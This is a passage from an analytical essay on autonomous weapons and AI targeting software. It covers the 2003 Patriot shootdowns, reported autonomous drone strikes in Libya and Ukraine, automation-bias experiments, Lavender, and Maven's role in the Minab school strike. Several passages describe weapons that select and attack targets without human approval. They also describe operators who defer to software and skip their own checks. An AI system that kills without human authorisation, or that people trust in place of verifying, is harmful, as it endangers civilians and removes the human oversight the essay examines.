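Mines are the simplest of these weapons and have met the most opposition, so the amount of computing in a weapon does not explain how much people object to it. A 1996 agreement under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts mines, and most states have since joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The Phalanx and the Harpy have caused much less protest. They attack things that civilians rarely own. As the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge, in an article that Rešlová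 reprints, a child in the street isn't going to have a high-powered radar in a backpack. Both weapons also stay active for only minutes or hours, usually away from towns. The ICRC described existing practice similarly in 2021 and warned that militaries were interested in relaxing all of these limits.

### Three legal tests

The legal duties in an attack stay with people, so a lawyer has to ask whether those people can still fulfil them when using a particular weapon. Three duties matter most.

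*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians, their property or people who are out of the fight. *Proportionality*, as in the earlier radar example, rules out civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. *Precautions* means checking the target, looking for ways to reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that either of the other rules forbids it.

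Software does best with the part of distinction that depends on what an object is. A tank is military by nature, so a program that can tell a tank from a bus has done most of what distinction requires in that case. Klare cites an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle, but better software can fix such errors. Other objects are military only because of how someone uses them. Klare mentions fighters who arm ordinary pickup trucks and hide the guns under tarpaulins. Software can't see through a tarpaulin, so identifying these trucks depends on knowing where they have been and who loaded them. A capable AI system might reason well from such evidence, but a drone that arrived two minutes ago doesn't have it.

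Computers are good at estimating how many people are within range of an explosion, which is one part of assessing proportionality. Military advantage is harder to assess, because it depends on the commander's plan and can change within the hour. Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit. Precautions require a person or machine to keep watching for a reason to stop the attack.

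If the target is a tank in open desert with no civilians nearby, the weapon's main task is to recognise the tank, since there is no civilian harm to weigh. It also matters whose tank it is and whether its crew is still fighting. A commander can deal with most of this in advance by limiting the weapon to tanks, in an area with no friendly vehicles, for the next hour. The commander has then made the legal judgement before launch, and it holds as long as nobody else enters the area. The weapon still needs a way to detect a surrender, such as the crew climbing out and waving a white cloth.

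An autonomous weapon can correctly recognize an enemy fighter and still be wrong to attack him, because he may be trying to surrender. A man in uniform with a rifle may be a lawful target, and ten seconds later the law may protect him even though he is wearing the same uniform. The software would have to distinguish surrender from flight, because an army may lawfully attack retreating troops. Limiting where or how long the weapon operates doesn't solve this, since fighters can surrender anywhere. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, a much stricter rule than it proposes for weapons that attack objects.

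Suppose a military truck is parked beside a clinic. Recognising the truck is not enough to establish that it is a lawful target, because it may be delivering wounded soldiers. If it is carrying ammunition, it is a lawful target, but the attacker still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. An attack at noon might kill thirty patients, while one at three in the morning might kill nobody. The ammunition might be routine stock, or the enemy might need it for an assault at dawn. The best precaution could be to wait until the truck drives away, but a drone with five minutes of battery left cannot wait that long.

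A commander could avoid the problem by forbidding the weapon to strike within 300 metres of any clinic. The weapon would then have to measure a distance instead of making a hard judgement, but the army would give up some lawful attacks. The rule also wouldn't protect a clinic missing from the map, such as one in a basement.

Neil Davison, in the UNODA collection, concludes that people launching autonomous weapons have to make their legal assessment earlier than usual, and therefore need very high confidence about what the weapons will do. He separates predictability, or knowing how a weapon will behave in given circumstances, from reliability, or how consistently it works as intended. A drone could hit trucks with perfect reliability and still be unpredictable in a town, because its users don't know which trucks it will encounter.

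People fail these tests too. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, noted in 2013 that defenders of autonomous weapons want to measure them against human soldiers, "which is not always a very high standard".

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen. Official inquiries into both cases documented in unusual detail how an automated weapon can fail in combat.

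On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer recognised these missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

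The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The crew lacked much of the information that could have corrected them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals in use. The Tornado's own transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path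 changed.

US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board, by contrast, counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. The British list is more useful to anyone designing such a system, because transponders will sometimes fail.

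Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered one of them to launch status. Two interceptors launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC report, quotes the official finding that soldiers broke the procedures for reaching launch status. The published summary did not explain why the batteries had reported a missile.

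According to Hawley, there was no missile, only a false track caused by radar interference. The officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to ready them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found White's aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

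US Patriot units fired on eleven targets in that war, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) calculates this as a failure rate of 18 per cent. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war. If each flight gave the Patriot units one chance to fire by mistake, they avoided doing so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The share of mistaken engagements was high because there were so few missiles to fire at; with 200 missiles, the same two errors would have made up about 1 per cent of engagements.

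This is why the board said the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to that war. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage, but it recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. He also doubts that more supervision can work well in a job that the general who commissioned his study described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

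### Attacks without human approval in Libya and Ukraine

The Patriot cases are well documented because a government investigated its own weapon and published at least a summary of its findings. Evidence from recent battlefields is much more limited.

In 2021 many newspapers reported that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt people down by itself. Their source was one paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) about a March 2020 offensive. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating forces, and that the autonomous weapons needed no data link to their operators. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets. Howitzers and rockets were also fired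 in the offensive, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

The manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine-learning software that could engage vehicles and people, but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Libya is therefore only a possible case of an autonomous attack. The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that had reached Libya, and nobody disputes that a Harpy picks its own targets.

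The evidence from Ukraine is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reported the case for the New York Times. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, but software chose the final target, according to Ukrainian officers and the specialists who examined the wreckage. According to The Insider, the system had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the debris but no communication antennas.

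All of this evidence comes from one side in a war, though it is based on physical remains. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could have called off the attack, but weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone without a radio might be flying to fixed coordinates. The claim that software chose the target depends on what the investigators learned from the onboard computer.

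Commentators also disagree about how autonomous the attack was. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist, calls it partial autonomy because people picked the general area. Both descriptions are defensible. The drone selected an object and attacked it without human approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and that decision most needed a legal judgement. The immediate cause of the deaths was that the drone could not steer around a building, which could also happen to a human pilot.

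Russia seems to have used weapons that select and attack targets themselves. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer when they took apart a Russian drone called the V2U, and that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware.

Evidence of Ukraine's own use of these weapons consists mostly of statements by officials and companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that a drone able to choose targets without contact with a pilot took part in strikes on Crimea, and that it is not in mass production. *Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers* (highplainsdem, 2026), a forum post, relays a Yahoo story in which a Ukrainian manufacturer tells New Scientist that ten drones killed Russians in a test with no human oversight or connection. McAuliffe mentions autonomous quadcopters near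 Bakhmut, apparently in the same test, but doubts that they selected targets because other reports describe them as pre-programmed. The manufacturer has an obvious commercial reason to report a success, and there is no public evidence that would let outsiders check its claim.

More modest forms of autonomy are routine. Pilots use drones like the Bumblebee every day, and the Bumblebee's manufacturer says it has flown more than 1,000 combat flights. But drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News. McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous features but thinks they are a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have launched.

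Activists at treaty talks in Geneva in November 2026 told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in some instances but not widely (WFTV, 2026). The public evidence fits that description, but it probably misses some cases. Kallenborn noted after the Libyan reports that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target. Investigators may have no way to tell the difference unless they recover the wreckage.

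## When a machine's advice becomes the decision

When decision-support software proposes targets, a person approves or rejects each one. If that person has no practical way to disagree with the software, the software still ends up choosing the targets.

An officer might have a hundred proposed targets on her screen, each with coordinates, a label such as "command post" and a confidence score. To reject one, she needs information from outside the proposal, such as a recent photograph or the word of a colleague who knows the street. Without that, she will approve whatever appears, and the air force would hit the same buildings without her. She also has no say over anything the software left off the list. Wood and colleagues add that the way a program presents a recommendation can incline people to take it for granted, even when the whole decision is formally theirs.

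A commander could measure how much an officer's approval of a machine's recommendations matters by adding twenty known mistakes to the list she reviews. If she rejects eighteen of them, she is making the decision, but if she rejects only one, the military has in effect delegated it to the machine.

Diplomats have mostly not addressed this kind of delegation. The working description of autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva does not cover software that only advises. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warn that adding such software could restart arguments over definitions.

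### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture. After they answered,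 a supposed teammate recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or switch.

The experiment had nine conditions. In eight, the teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and gave either right or wrong advice. In the ninth, there was no advice.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Switching also varied with confidence. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those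 with a perfect score.

Switching measures how much people rely on advice, which is a bias only if they rely on it too much. Some of the advice was right, and many participants needed it. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who does barely better than chance is sensible to follow a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often a trained soldier would approve a bad target.

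In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to answering that question by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. The totals used for those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

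The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it did not, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain this, but the cadets were also already much better at recognising the aircraft, took the test three years after the public, and were students earning a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar tests on sergeants and mid-career officers.

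They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they treat as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds did not reject the advice.

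People may become worse at checking software as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and its wary reviewers catch half of the mistakes, leaving 50. A better program gets ten wrong and its trusting reviewers catch one, leaving nine. The second arrangement harms far fewer people, but its reviewers contribute almost nothing and will be of little help when a new kind of situation arises.

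### What meaningful human control requires

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains that human control is meaningful only if the person in the loop understands what the system is doing, monitors it, can step in, and is answerable for the result.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its behaviour trace back to a person who understands it.

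To apply the first condition to the officer's list, we can ask whether the list would change if the facts did. Children in a building are a reason not to bomb it, so a barracks that becomes a school should drop off the list. It will stay on if the software works from an old label, and the officer can correct the error only if she has newer information.

To meet the second condition, someone has to know what the software examines, how often it goes wrong and what an approval commits them to. An officer who wrongly believes the software has checked the age of the photographs doesn't understand it well enough.

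That person could be someone other than the officer at the screen, such as a commander who studies the test results, restricts the list to isolated radar sites and insists on recent imagery. Both conditions could then hold even if the officer approves each target quickly. If she sees only the evidence the software selected, she could fail both even after spending an hour on each target. A longer review helps only if it brings in something the software didn't have. Who deserves the blame when nobody understood the system is a separate, moral question.

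### How long a review takes

Getto (2026) argues in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that people who approve a thousand recommendations in a day are rubber-stamping them. Whether he is right depends on how many people share the work and what each can check.

| Time per target | Time for 1,000 targets | What a reviewer can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | That the coordinates match the label, and that no warning is attached | Whether the label is true |
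| 10 minutes | 167 hours | The date of the latest image, visible changes to the site, public maps, lists of protected places | Who uses the building at which hours, and whether an informant is credible |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | Several sources against each other, and the likely harm at different times of day | Whatever no source has recorded |

At 20 seconds per entry, one person could approve the whole list in a morning, but could only confirm that the entries are in order. In ten minutes, a reviewer can find many errors about buildings, because buildings stay where they are and show up in photographs. Ten minutes is much less useful for checking people, because a reviewer can't tell in that time whether a telephone has changed hands or why a man visited a certain house.

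Twenty-one reviewers could do the 167 hours of work in one eight-hour shift. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Adding 21 reviewers would offset about 1 per cent of that saving in staff. Skilled reviewers are scarce, and a missile launcher may drive away while they read. But when the targets are fixed sites, a military that reviews them in seconds has chosen to do so.

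### Lavender

The best-known dispute about rushed approval concerns Lavender, a database the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Outsiders know about it mainly from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, notably for +972 Magazine in 2024. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of the reporting, the software scores each person on patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets.

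Some of these signs are ambiguous in a war. A fighter may change address often to avoid detection, but a family may also move often to escape bombardment.

Israel replies that a human operator must approve any lethal action, and it has played down its targeting software by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. Both statements could be true without answering the criticism, because a list that ranks people for attack still matters a great deal if the operator simply follows it.

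Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. If they are right, the most important decision was the choice of the score at which a person became a target, which someone made before any operator saw a name.

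The choice of threshold can greatly change the share of civilians on the list, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a population of one million adults includes 20,000 fighters. A lenient threshold might flag 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. The list would then contain 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so 35 per cent of the people on it would be civilians, even though the software misjudged only 1 per cent of all civilians. A stricter threshold might flag 60 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of the civilians. That list would contain 12,000 fighters and 980 civilians, so civilians would make up under 8 per cent of it.

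A commander who picks the lenient threshold adds 6,000 fighters and 8,820 civilians to the list. Operators would have to remove those civilians one at a time, using evidence that already made them look like fighters. Records of how long approvals took and how many names operators rejected would settle much of the argument about whether operators could do this.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States used Maven heavily in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. US and allied planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the attack hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven, according to the Los Angeles Times'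 *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. NDTV estimated that 120 children were killed. The Los Angeles Times later put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials gave totals of 168 to 180, and as of March the US government had confirmed none of these figures, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

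Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times how the school became a target. It stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images indicate that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

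In this account, the school was listed as a barracks because people, not a program, had classified the site that way years earlier and nobody had corrected the entry. A slower process without AI would have started from the same error.

Maven may still have contributed, because it shortened the time in which someone might have noticed the problem. Officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This would be an error of omission, because the staff took the lack of a warning to mean the target was sound. Neither aircraft experiment tested for that.

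Palantir says that finding deficiencies in the intelligence is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, since software can meet its contract while its users rely on it for something else. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the process failed to respond to the most important reason against the attack, and some of the people running it misunderstood their main tool.

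Staffing was also a problem. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 21 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, and ten people would need just over two. Real civilian-harm reviews probably take longer, and one might not have raised doubts about the school. But the building had been a school for years, and Washington, not the enemy, set the deadline by choosing the day the war began.

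The official findings remain secret. Within days of the attack, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Central Command then appointed a general from outside its ranks to lead a formal investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review. UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

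By then the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included language meant to force its release. By 22 November the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to a Russian news report that drew on The Atlantic. The public explanation therefore rests mostly on anonymous officials, and the full report could change how much blame falls on Maven.

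### Software as a check on people

People also make mistakes that they could have avoided by trusting software more. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Software could also look for reasons not to attack. NDTV reports that several targeting experts would like software to check targets against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any discrepancy. Such a check could have found evidence of the school at Minab, which operated openly and had its own website. Reuters found archived copies of the site.

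The saving in labour could be large. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are mislabelled, and that a program flags eight of those along with 5 per cent of the sound ones. Reviewers then have about 58 cases to examine. At an hour each, that takes 58 hours instead of 1,000, and gives them a proper chance to catch eight of the ten errors. The other two become more dangerous, because the program appears to have cleared them. A military would have to keep examining a random sample of unflagged targets, partly to learn how many errors the program misses.

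There is little evidence that this works in practice. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that they had already caught some anomalies, but the account doesn't include how many, or how often the warnings were false. The general approach has somewhat better support. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the best designs against automation bias push users to verify an output independently, whereas simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust.

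In its unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon expects AI to corroborate intelligence by quickly comparing data from several sources. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

A military could go further and let the software block an attack. For example, the software could refuse to add a building to a strike list without an image from the past three months, unless an officer recorded a reason for an exception. This also delegates a decision to a machine, but a mistaken block usually causes a delay or a missed target, while a mistaken approval can kill a classroom of children. The rule would be hardest to keep at the start of a war, when commanders want a thousand targets by morning and officers can justify each exception in a sentence.

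## Moral arguments for and against letting machines kill

Suppose an air force can send either human crews or an autonomous weapon against the same kinds of targets. In 100 strikes, the crews wrongly kill 4 civilians on average, and the machine wrongly kills 2. Either way, the strikes destroy the same targets and kill 300 enemy fighters whom the air force may lawfully attack.

Anyone who counts only wrongful deaths will choose the machine in this example. Many philosophers would not, and some would reject it even if it never made a mistake. The example stipulates how well the machine performs but leaves open whether a machine ought to make such decisions at all, which Asaro (2012) treats as a separate question in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*.

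### The responsibility gap

This objection began with civilian machines. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by describing in the manual what the machine will do. A user who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

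A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory makes responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which ground it crossed easily, uses that record to choose a route, and falls into a hole. The operator didn't choose the route, and the programmer wrote a sound program that then acted on data it gathered on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

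Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft with an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to use a weapon for whose killings nobody can normally answer.
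2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot either, because the orders influenced the machine without determining what it did.
4. The machine cannot answer, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such a machine to war.

Sparrow defends the first step as a minimum of respect for the people killed. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why. On the fourth step, he argues that punishment only makes sense for something whose suffering can move us. If an AI could suffer like that, we would have to mourn it as we mourn a soldier, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

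This argument implies that the air force should send the crews, even though they kill twice as many civilians, because someone can answer for those four deaths. But it applies only to machines with a good deal of autonomy. Sparrow accepts that commanders answer for existing weapons that may go astray, just as they do for artillery shells. He worries about more autonomous machines, which he compares to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. The Harpy, which checks radar signals against a list, has far less autonomy than that.

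Sparrow objects to weapons that make it normal for no one to be to blame for a death. He does not require that someone be at fault every time. Accidents happen in war, and American investigators found that the Patriot crew in the 2003 Tornado shootdown had followed the rules.

Armed forces usually reply that commanders accept the risk when they deploy a weapon. Sparrow thinks this would punish officers for choices they did not control. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to take responsibility for whatever the machine does and, having volunteered, can hardly complain of unfairness. The relatives of someone it kills may still feel cheated, since a general who has accepted responsibility can explain why she sent the machine but not why it took their son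 for a threat. Her explanation would be respectable if testing had shown that the machine would kill half as many civilians as a human crew.

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, suggests more practical remedies. States could name the responsible person in advance, divide responsibility among several people, or fit the machines with recorders and review the footage of every lethal use. He also asks whether commanders would understand the software well enough for a court to convict them. Under existing law, a commander is guilty of a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it.

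Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the resulting killings. They argue that giving a deadly task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, and that the child's limited autonomy does not excuse the adults. They think the same goes for anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot.

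Their other reply is an analogy with engineering. A bridge has to meet a certain standard of reliability, which they call its "tolerance level". The engineer answers for building it to that standard, the inspector for checking it, and the driver for obeying the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could have done more good elsewhere. Weapons could have a tolerance level too. Regulators would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would keep to the conditions it assumes.

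Simpson and Müller concede that some civilians would die even though everyone had met their obligations, and that nobody would be to blame. They think such deaths can be permissible, so the choice of standard is crucial.

### What error rate is tolerable

Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technically feasible. The machine in the example meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if nobody could reduce its wrongful killings to 1 in 100 strikes, for instance with a better sensor.

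They also reject simply adding up deaths, using an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy reduces everyone's risk to 1 in a million, which leaves 20 deaths. Another reduces the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises that of the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. We would expect one death in the large group and ten in the small one, or 11 in total. The second policy saves more lives, but nobody could justify it to the million people it makes five times as likely to die.

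Replacing an air force's crews with machines could benefit people on both sides. The crews would be out of danger and enemy civilians would be safer than before, though the two groups would not benefit equally.

Whether everyone does gain depends on where the mistakes happen. Here is one way the totals of 4 and 2 could arise:

| Wrongful civilian deaths | Human crews | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 strikes in towns | 3 | 0 |
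| 50 strikes in villages | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

The machine makes townspeople much safer but villagers twice as likely to die. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the air force should use the machine only in towns and keep sending crews to the villages, which would also reduce the total to 1. To justify a weapon, its users therefore need to know its error rate for each group of people it endangers, not just the average.

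Relying on a tolerance level also means assuming that the weapon in use is the one engineers tested. If it learns in the field, as Matthias feared, its 2 wrongful deaths could become 1 or 6. An air force could freeze the software and retest every update, but a weapon that can't adapt might be easier for the enemy to fool.

The responsibility gap is a strong objection to weapons whose error rates are unknown or changing. It is much weaker against a weapon used in conditions where its engineers have thoroughly tested it, because people can answer for deciding to use it.

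### Human dignity

Asaro's objection does not depend on error rates. He argues roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to kill someone unless a responsible agent has considered whether the killing is justified.
2. Considering this means interpreting the law and judging the particular situation, which no calculation can replace.
3. An officer can pass on the authority to kill only to another responsible human, and must then supervise that person.
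4. A human must therefore make an informed decision in every use of lethal force.

Asaro bases the first step on the rights to life and to due process, and compares killing in war to a trial. Defendants have a right to argue before other people about whether a rule applies to them. Asaro would reject an automated judge however well it performed, and he would also reject an automated weapon, "even if measurably better than human performance".

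Heyns asks whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, even if they save lives on average. If it is, he writes, no other consideration can justify using them. He thinks a human being has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each death. When he presented his report, he called war without reflection "mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also points out that people sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, while machines built to meet the legal minimum would not. Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce their targets to data points.

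By this argument, the duty to consider a person's life extends to enemy fighters, so all 302 people the machine kills are wronged. If the crews made a considered decision before each strike, they wronged only the 4 civilians. On this view, killing two fewer civilians does very little to make up for wronging so many more people.

Asaro would also question whether the air force has to choose between crews and machine. If software is better at telling civilians from fighters, it can advise the crews, who would still make the decision. This would be the best option if people and software caught different mistakes and together killed only 1 civilian in every 100 strikes. But if the crews sometimes overruled good advice, and crews and software together killed 3, one more civilian would die in every 100 strikes than if the machine decided alone. Asaro's principle requires the air force to accept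 that extra death and keep the decision human. It also requires the crews to have enough time, training and information to make a real decision.

Artillery is a problem for this argument. Gunners fire at coordinates, often without seeing who is there, so if killing someone without individual consideration violates their dignity, artillery does too. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, argued that autonomous weapons are different because they fail to express respect for enemy fighters, or even express disrespect. A 2016 reply with the same main title calls this contrast with accepted weapons illusory.

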